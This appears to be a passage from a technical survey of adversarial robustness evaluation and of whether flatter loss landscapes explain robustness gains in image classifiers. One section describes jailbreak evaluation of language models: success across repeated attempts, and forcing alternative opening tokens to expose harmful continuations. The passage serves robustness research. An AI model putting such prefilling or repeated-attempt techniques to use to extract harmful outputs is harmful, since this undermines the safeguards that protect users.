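*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) recommends AutoAttack alongside an older checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, varied attacks and proof that each attack has converged. Several simple checks can also reveal that an attack is failing:

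- Accuracy should never rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The FGSM-trained network's rise from 38% to 91% fails this check.
- PGD should do at least as well as FGSM at the same budget, and more steps shouldn't make it worse.
- An attack that uses gradients should normally beat one that sees only the outputs, as it did for AWP.
- Accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is large enough.

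The last check works because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough. The model can give grey only one label, so its true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%. A measured accuracy of 30% at that budget would mean that the attack had missed some of the model's errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore advises raising the budget until accuracy reaches 0%.

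Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. The CVaR network described earlier had plausible accuracy under PGD but zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Comparing different types of perturbation

A robustness curve needs a single strength scale, but snow, blur and L∞ noise have no common unit. A model might score 60% against light snow and 30% against strong L∞ noise only because of the strengths the tester chose.

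*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) addressed this by calibrating each attack against networks trained to resist it. Its score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness, is the sum of a model's accuracies at several sizes of one attack, divided by the same sum for networks trained on that attack at those sizes. If the model scores 60%, 40% and 20% and the specially trained networks score 80%, 70% and 50%, the result is 120/200, or 60 out of 100. A score near 100 means that the model resists the attack about as well as if it had trained on it. The score measures robustness to unforeseen attacks only if the model has not trained on the attack being tested.

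This work later grew into the ImageNet-UA benchmark. The experiments of Dai and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues continue the same approach with mixtures of attacks. Dai and colleagues' union accuracy depends heavily on the size chosen for each attack, since one very strong attack can bring it close to zero for every model.

Scionis and colleagues calibrate by comparing models with each other. For each image, they record the largest d that any model in the pool achieves, and call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. If one model has distances of 2 and 8 on two images and another has 6 and 4, the frontier has 6 and 8. Each model's total is 10 and the frontier's is 14, so both models score 71%. Adding a better model to the pool would lower both scores even though neither model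 had changed.

The index shows that a model's ranking under one norm can be a poor guide to its ranking under another. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on L∞ attacks ranked first of 20 under L∞ but 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A model trained on L1 attacks ranked first under L1, third under L2 and 16th under L∞. On ImageNet, though, the same five models filled the top half under L1, L2 and L0, which counts how many values change. The framework covers only norm-bounded perturbations so far, so it doesn't replace tests with snow or distortion.

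### Strength in attacks on language models

Prompts have no agreed counterpart to ε. A jailbreak may add 20 meaningless characters or rewrite the whole request, and neither the number of changed words nor their distance in the embedding space measures how hard the attack is to resist.

A tester can increase the size of a perturbation to a model's hidden activations and record how often the model gives a harmful answer at each size. This produces a curve for one model at one layer. Comparing models is harder because their activations differ in scale.

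The number of attempts is easier to interpret. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 2%, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. An average success rate of 2% could also mean that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, in which case 100 attempts per request succeed for only 2% of requests. The success rate for one attempt is the same in both cases, but a plot of success against the number of attempts distinguishes them. MixAT's at-least-one rate measures something different, since it combines several kinds of attack rather than repeated attempts with one kind.

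Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, replace the yes-or-no result for each answer with a graded risk for each prompt. They force the model to start its answer with each of the 100 most likely opening tokens (words or parts of words), generate 100 answers for each token, and record how often a judge calls the answers harmful.

They summarise these risks with two scores. The Distributional Harmfulness Score weights each opening by how likely the model is to use it, and the Average Harmfulness Score weights all openings equally. Suppose a model opens with "I" 90% of the time and never continues harmfully, and opens with "Here" 10% of the time and continues harmfully in 80% of those cases. The weighted score is 8% and the unweighted score is 40%. A single sampled answer would usually look safe and would not reveal the risk of opening with "Here".

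With every opening included and enough samples, the weighted score equals the ordinary attack success rate for that prompt. The method therefore measures the same harm, but also shows which openings lead to it. On a robustness curve, the score would replace the quantity on the vertical axis, and the horizontal axis would still need a measure of attack strength, such as the number of attempts.

The unweighted score can exaggerate the danger, because it counts the hundredth most likely opening as much as the first. Even if none of 100 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The procedure requires 10,000 answers per prompt and control over the model's first token, which many commercial services don't allow.

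Zhou and Wang tested three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, using nine kinds of jailbreak. For some prompts, the most likely opening of the model's response looked safe, but some alternative openings were high-risk. They also tested a decoder that steers the model away from risky openings, and the strongest attacks without this defence weren't always the strongest with it. The attack with the highest success rate before a defence is added may therefore not be the best one for testing that defence.

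## Whether flatter loss landscapes explain the gains

Robustness tests show how well a training method works, but not why. Many of the methods described so far are usually said to work because they flatten the loss landscape. AWP and SAM are designed to do this, and developers of other methods often cite a smooth-looking plot of the loss to explain their results. But "flat" has several definitions, and the same network's loss landscape can be flat by one and sharp by another.

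### Measures of sharpness

The most common evidence is a picture. The researcher picks two random directions in weight space, u and v, and plots the loss

L(θ + m₁ · u/‖u‖ + m₂ · v/‖v‖)

as a surface, with m₁ and m₂ running from −1 to 1. The picture shows two directions out of millions. Random directions also mostly miss the few steep ones, as the AWP experiments showed.

Other measures give a single number, and many use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the most curved direction. If the slope is zero, moving the weights a short distance r in that direction raises the loss by ½λr². The earlier two-weight loss, 0.5 + 20a² + 0.2b², has eigenvalues of 40 and 0.4, so a move of 0.1 raises it by at most 0.2.

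The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, here 40.4. With n weights, a move of length r in a random direction raises the loss by r² · trace/(2n) on average, or 0.101 in this example. Upward and downward curvature cancel in the trace, so a loss with curvatures of 3 and −3 has a trace of zero. Yu and colleagues avoided this cancellation in their study of activation functions by squaring the Hessian's diagonal entries before averaging them.

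Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measure the rise in the loss directly. Let R(θ) be the average loss on test images after a PGD attack on the network with weights θ. Their two measures are

average-case sharpness = average over ν of R(θ + ν) − R(θ)

worst-case sharpness = max over ν of R(θ + ν) − R(θ)

where ν can change each layer's weights by at most a fraction ξ of their norm. They set ξ to 0.5 for the average case and 0.00075 for the worst case. A change half the size of the layer itself is enormous, so the average-case measure describes a wide region around the weights more than the curvature at the weights themselves.

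Relative sharpness, which Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) use in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, is the trace for one layer multiplied by the squared norm of that layer's weights:

κ = ‖w‖² · trace(H)

Researchers who measure the adversarial loss must also decide whether to attack the network again each time they move its weights. Stutz and colleagues repeat the attack each time. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, hold the adversarial examples fixed, as is more common for Hessians, because accounting for the attacker's response would take too much computation.

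Fixing the attacker's choice can greatly change the measured curvature. Suppose a model has one weight w, and the attacker can make the loss either w or −w. The attacker picks the larger, so the loss under attack is |w|, which rises in both directions from zero. If the researcher fixes the attacker's choice, the loss is a straight line with no curvature.

### The rescaling problem

Some of these measures can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, trained to output 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

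½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

All pairs of weights whose product is 1 give the same function and zero loss. The Hessian at these points has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The top eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Raising the second weight by 0.1 at (10, 0.1) doubles the output and raises the loss to 0.5. At (1, 1), no change to the weights of length 0.1 raises the loss above about 0.011.

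The two networks are identical to an attacker who alters inputs, but one is 50 times as sharp as the other. The trace has the same problem because it equals the top eigenvalue here.

The same thing happens in full-size networks. Stutz and colleagues rescaled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without affecting its robustness. Its top eigenvalue was originally 1,990, but it fell to 505 when they scaled the network up by a factor of 2 and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down by a factor of 2. They also found no correlation between the top eigenvalue and robustness across their networks.

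Relative measures solve this particular problem. If each weight can change by up to 10%, the product can rise to at most 1.21 and the loss to at most 0.022 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Relative sharpness is also the same at both points, since for either layer it equals w₁²w₂² = 1.

### The argument from flatness

Even if the training method flattens the loss and a flat loss makes a network robust, the flattening may not explain why the method improves robustness. People usually argue that it does, but the method might improve robustness in some other way, just as a medicine that lowers a patient's temperature may cure the infection by killing bacteria.

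### Which landscape a method flattens

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of the first step. At the end of each epoch, the method mixes the network's new weights with those kept from the previous epoch. The share of the old weights grows from 18% in the first epoch to 93% in epoch 120. The method also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images, after rescaling each set of logits to length 1.

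With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two components together raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.33% to 48.80% at the best checkpoint, and from 41.36% to 47.97% at the end of training. When plotted along two directions, the loss varied less for the network trained with weight mixing than for the PGD-trained network. Liu and colleagues took this flatter loss as a sign of higher robust accuracy.

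The plot is weak evidence that flatter loss landscapes explain the gains. The random directions have length 1 whatever the size of the weights, and the plotting formula doesn't adjust for each layer's scale. If one network's weights have a norm of 50 and the other's 100, a step of length 1 changes the first by 2% and the second by 1%, so the second could look flatter for that reason alone.

Adjusting for scale doesn't make plots reliable either. Stutz and colleagues scaled their directions layer by layer and found that training with smaller batches, or with the Adam optimiser, improved robustness although the landscape looked less flat. In their plots, AWP looked flat in random directions but very sharp in worst-case ones. Yet by their numerical measure, AWP was flatter than plain PGD training in the worst case, with a sharpness of 2.68 compared with 6.48.

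There is also the question of which landscape a method flattens. Rothen, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing generalization in high-energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks*, measured both in the same networks. Their small classifiers separated sprays of particles produced by Higgs boson decays from background sprays. These are the top eigenvalues for the Higgs examples:

| Training | Input landscape | Weight landscape |
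|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| FGSM | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| PGD | 0.056 | 0.72 |

PGD training made the input landscape fifteen times flatter but the weight landscape more than twice as sharp. SAM flattened only the weight landscape. Attributing the gains to a "flatter" landscape is therefore ambiguous without specifying which landscape.

Rothen and colleagues then tested whether networks trained on data from one physics simulator worked on data from another. In one direction, SAM closed 44% of the gap to a network trained on the second simulator, and PGD training closed 46%. In the other direction, SAM closed 20% and PGD training closed 76%. A flatter weight landscape can't explain both methods' gains, since PGD training made the landscape sharper and still helped at least as much as SAM.

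This may not apply to image classifiers. The networks had only 88,001 parameters, and the Hessians covered only the last layer's weights and five of the 40 particles in each spray. Rothen and colleagues tested transfer between simulators rather than accuracy under attack, and they measured the ordinary loss, whereas the AWP study plotted the adversarial loss.

### Flatness protects a small neighbourhood

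The second step, from flatness to robustness, has some mathematical support. Walter and colleagues split a network into two parts: the earlier layers, which turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer, which has weights w. Because the last layer is linear, a change to the features has the same effect as some change to w. A loss that stays low under small changes to w should therefore also stay low under small changes to the features.

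Their theorem makes this precise for a network at a minimum of its loss. Suppose the features have length at least r and change by at most L per unit of change in the image. An L2 perturbation of size δ then raises the cross-entropy loss by at most

(L²κ / 2r²) · δ² + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) · δ³

where κ is the relative sharpness of the last layer at the clean image, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features.

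Flattening the loss lowers κ and shrinks the first term, but does nothing to the second. Even with κ at zero, the bound keeps the rise in loss below some tolerance τ only for perturbations up to

δ = (r/L²) · (24τ/km)^⅓

With 10 classes, 512 features, r = L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this radius is 0.078. If the features can change ten times as fast, it falls to 0.0008. So a flat last layer gives little protection when the earlier layers magnify small changes in the image.

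The assumption about a minimum is also strong. For a single image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is zero only when the model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, and κ is then zero as well. The final bound leaves out a gradient term that is present for any real image and matters more than the curvature term when perturbations are small enough.

Adversarial training may not get close to a minimum. Feng and Paudice prove that for any perturbation budget and number of training steps, there is a data set on which gradient descent leaves a linear classifier's adversarial loss at least a fixed amount above its minimum.

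Walter and colleagues use the bound to show how sharpness relates to robustness, and that flatness makes a model robust close to an input but not further away. They say they don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

### Flat regions where the model is wrong

For cross-entropy loss, relative sharpness has an exact formula:

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The pⱼ are the class probabilities. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the model is undecided, 0.18 when it gives one class a probability of 0.9, and 0.002 when it gives one class 0.999. The formula doesn't contain the correct label, so if the features have the same length, the loss is as flat for a model that is 99.9% sure a cat is a truck as for one that is 99.9% sure it is a cat.

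Walter and colleagues measured relative sharpness along ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255. It rose, peaked around the decision boundary, where the model is least certain, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attacks ended in flat regions where the model misclassified the input with high confidence, which Walter and colleagues call the "uncanny valley".

Every classifier that uses more than one label has a decision boundary, which is a ridge under this measure. For the network to be robust, its ridges must be far from real images, but measuring flatness at those images doesn't show how far away the ridges are.

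The results cover four network designs and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the networks had only ordinary training, so the results don't show how often attacks on adversarially trained networks end in such regions. Walter and colleagues' argument that the curvature in earlier layers comes from the last layer also doesn't apply to transformers, because attention adds its own curvature.

### Flattening the loss without moving the boundary

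By the formula, multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 should make the network look flatter. The order of the classes stays the same, so no prediction changes, but the probabilities move closer to 0 and 1.

The linear classifier from the start, with weights (2, −1) and input (0.3, 0.2), can show the effect. Multiplying its weights by 50 gives (100, −50). This table shows the loss as an L2 attacker moves the input straight towards the boundary and past it:

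| Distance moved | Loss, original weights | Loss, weights × 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.000000002 |
| 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.00005 |
| 0.179 (boundary) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 7.95 |

The attacker needs exactly the same budget for both classifiers, but the second one's loss is almost perfectly flat near the clean input. Its relative sharpness is about 0.000003, compared with 0.16 for the original. This measure was designed to withstand rescaling, but it does so only when the network's outputs stay the same. Multiplying the logits changes the model's confidence.

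Walter and colleagues did the same to trained networks, multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 with no further training. Their attack was very weak, an L2 perturbation of 0.025 that left the original ResNet-18 with 90.33% accuracy. At large factors, the loss hardly rose on most images. On the rest, it stayed nearly flat for much of the attack and then rose sharply, as in the right-hand column above.

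They present this as support for their theory, because flatter networks had smaller increases in loss. Images with lower relative sharpness also had wider flat regions around them. But these regions weren't wide enough to prevent wrong labels, and a wider region in the scaled network doesn't mean the network's decision boundary has moved.

A training method that merely makes a network more confident will flatten the ordinary loss at clean images, which weakens any claim based on that flatness. Such a method may also mask the gradients that PGD follows.

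### How sharpness changes during training

The adversarially trained particle-physics networks had sharper weight landscapes than ordinary ones. In He, Luo and colleagues' image classifiers, PGD training lowered the Hessian trace in early modules but raised it in deep ones. If adversarial training worked by flattening the weight landscape, adversarially trained networks should be flatter than ordinary ones.

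Feng and Paudice got a different result when they trained networks by gradient descent on the full data set with a constant step size η. In ordinary training, the top eigenvalue tends to rise to about 2/η, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1, and then hover there. This threshold can be derived from the loss ½λw², where each step replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so w jumps across the minimum and lands farther from it each time.

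Under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw these two stages with different architectures, data sets and methods of generating adversarial examples. In their comparison, adversarial training therefore ended in a flatter region of the loss landscape than ordinary training did.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, report the opposite trend late in adversarial training, when the Hessian's eigenvalues keep growing while robustness on new data declines. The learning rate may account for the difference. Xu and Zhang study training with small random batches and a learning rate that drops partway through. A tenfold drop raises the 2/η limit tenfold, which allows much sharper weights.

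Xu and Zhang's theory also suggests that the effect of sharpness depends on how much random batches make the weights jitter. Their bound on the adversarial loss contains a term that multiplies the curvature in each direction by half the variance of the jitter there. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 20 and a variance of 0.01, the term is 0.1. If a lower learning rate cuts the variance to 0.001, the term falls to 0.01, and robustness improves for a while. If the curvature later grows to 300, the term reaches 0.15, higher than at the start.

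On this account, AWP helps by suppressing the largest curvatures, though Xu and Zhang suggest it may suppress them more than is good for training. They also cite earlier work that found no single measure reliably predicts how robust a network will be on new data.

### Robustness without flatness

Two studies changed something other than the attack and measured both flatness and robustness. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares ways of spreading adversarial training over several machines. In centralised training, all the machines update one shared network, while in decentralised training, each machine keeps its own copy and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies. The differences between copies help training escape narrow valleys in the loss.

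Cao and colleagues prove that decentralised training escapes local minima faster, and so favours flatter weights, when the batches are large and the perturbation budget is small enough. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were consistent with this. At larger budgets, however, decentralised training sometimes produced the sharper network.

With large batches, the decentralised networks were still more accurate on clean images and under AutoAttack, even when their loss landscapes were sharper. Cao and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, because the centralised version reduced the training loss less at large budgets. Someone who looked only at the small budgets could easily have credited the whole advantage to flatness.

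By contrast, the activation study supports the link between flat weight landscapes and robustness. Yu and colleagues varied the curvature of three families of activation functions from 1 to 50. Robustness was best at moderate activation curvature, where the weight landscape was also flattest. The robustness curves for the three families nearly overlapped up to a curvature of about 15, so the exact shape of the function mattered little.

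But activation curvature also affects how much a network can learn, and a network that can't fit the data well may be less robust for that reason, however sharp or flat its loss landscape is.

### The evidence from many networks

The strongest evidence for the flatness explanation comes from Stutz and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many adversarial training methods and settings. Across these networks, average-case sharpness correlated at 0.85 with the loss under PGD attack. Worst-case sharpness correlated at only 0.54, which is surprising because AWP perturbs weights in the worst-case direction.

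Several other results fit the same pattern. Sharpness began to rise at the epoch where robust overfitting set in, and early stopping selected flatter weights. Within individual methods, settings with lower adversarial loss generally also had flatter weights. The pattern also held for sharpness measured on training images, so the measure doesn't merely reflect information about the test set. Networks from RobustBench, most with different architectures, were flatter and more robust than those Stutz and colleagues trained.

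These are some of their results for fully trained networks, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives the accuracy with early stopping.

| Training | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.21 | 6.48 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 2.72 | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 4.20 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
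| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 | 43.8% | 44.5% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.69 | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The correlation of 0.85 is with adversarial loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean fewer errors. A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3. The overfitted PGD network's adversarial loss reached about 4 because it gave high probability to many wrong answers. Shrinking its logits towards zero would lower the loss towards 2.3 and flatten it without correcting any errors.

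Confidence therefore affects both quantities that Stutz and colleagues correlate, which may explain part of the correlation. For example, label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, cut average-case sharpness almost in half but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Across the 19 methods in the full table, the correlation between average-case sharpness and robust error (the share of images misclassified under attack) is about 0.66.

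Most of that correlation reflects robust overfitting, because the published sharpness values mostly separate networks that overfitted from networks that didn't. With early stopping, plain PGD training comes within about a point of TRADES, AWP and AutoAugment. Across the same 19 methods, sharpness at the end of training has almost no correlation (−0.02) with the errors of the early-stopped versions. The table doesn't give the sharpness of the early-stopped versions themselves, so flatness might still matter among them.

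Flatness also leaves large differences in robust accuracy unexplained. Entropy-SGD (an optimiser that seeks flat regions), label noise and training on extra unlabelled images all ended with an average-case sharpness of about 0.3, yet their robust accuracies were 41.4%, 43.8% and 51.1%. Using the SiLU activation function led to higher average-case sharpness than plain PGD training, but also higher robust accuracy.

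Stutz and colleagues have good evidence that robust networks tend to have flatter adversarial losses. But a correlation isn't enough to support their stronger claim that simple techniques such as AutoAugment and weight decay work by improving flatness. AutoAugment adds variety to the training images, which would reduce overfitting anyway, and a network that overfits less could be flatter as a result.

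### What a causal test would need

A causal test has to change sharpness and nothing else that affects robustness. Multiplying the logits comes close. It can change sharpness at clean images by a factor of thousands without changing robust accuracy. So flatness of that kind isn't enough to make a network robust, though flattening the adversarial loss in some other way might still help.

To test whether flatness causes AWP's gain in robustness, an experimenter could keep the weight perturbations but add a penalty that holds sharpness at the level of plain PGD training. If the gain remained, flatness would not be the cause. The experimenter could also remove the weight perturbations and penalise sharpness directly until it fell to AWP's level. If flatness were the cause, this should produce about the same gain. Neither result would be fully convincing alone, because a penalty can interfere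 with training in other ways.

The networks would need the same learning-rate schedule, amount of computation and early-stopping rule. A drop in the learning rate affects both sharpness and robust overfitting, so it could make them correlate even if neither causes the other. The networks should also fit the training data about equally well. Heavy weight perturbation gives very flat networks that are less robust because they have learned less, and Cao and colleagues' centralised networks were also poorly optimised.

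The experimenter should choose a relative sharpness measure before seeing the results, since trying five measures gives five chances to find a match. The experimenter should apply it after scaling each network's logits to a common level of confidence, and rerun the attack each time the weights change. Each setting needs several training runs, since many of the gains are only two or three percentage points.

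For attack-agnostic training, the test would also have to include attacks the networks hadn't trained on. Stutz and colleagues' correlations concern L∞ perturbations, the type their networks trained on. A loss landscape over the weights that is flat under L∞ attacks could be steep under StAdv or artificial snow, so the experimenter would have to measure sharpness separately for each type of attack.
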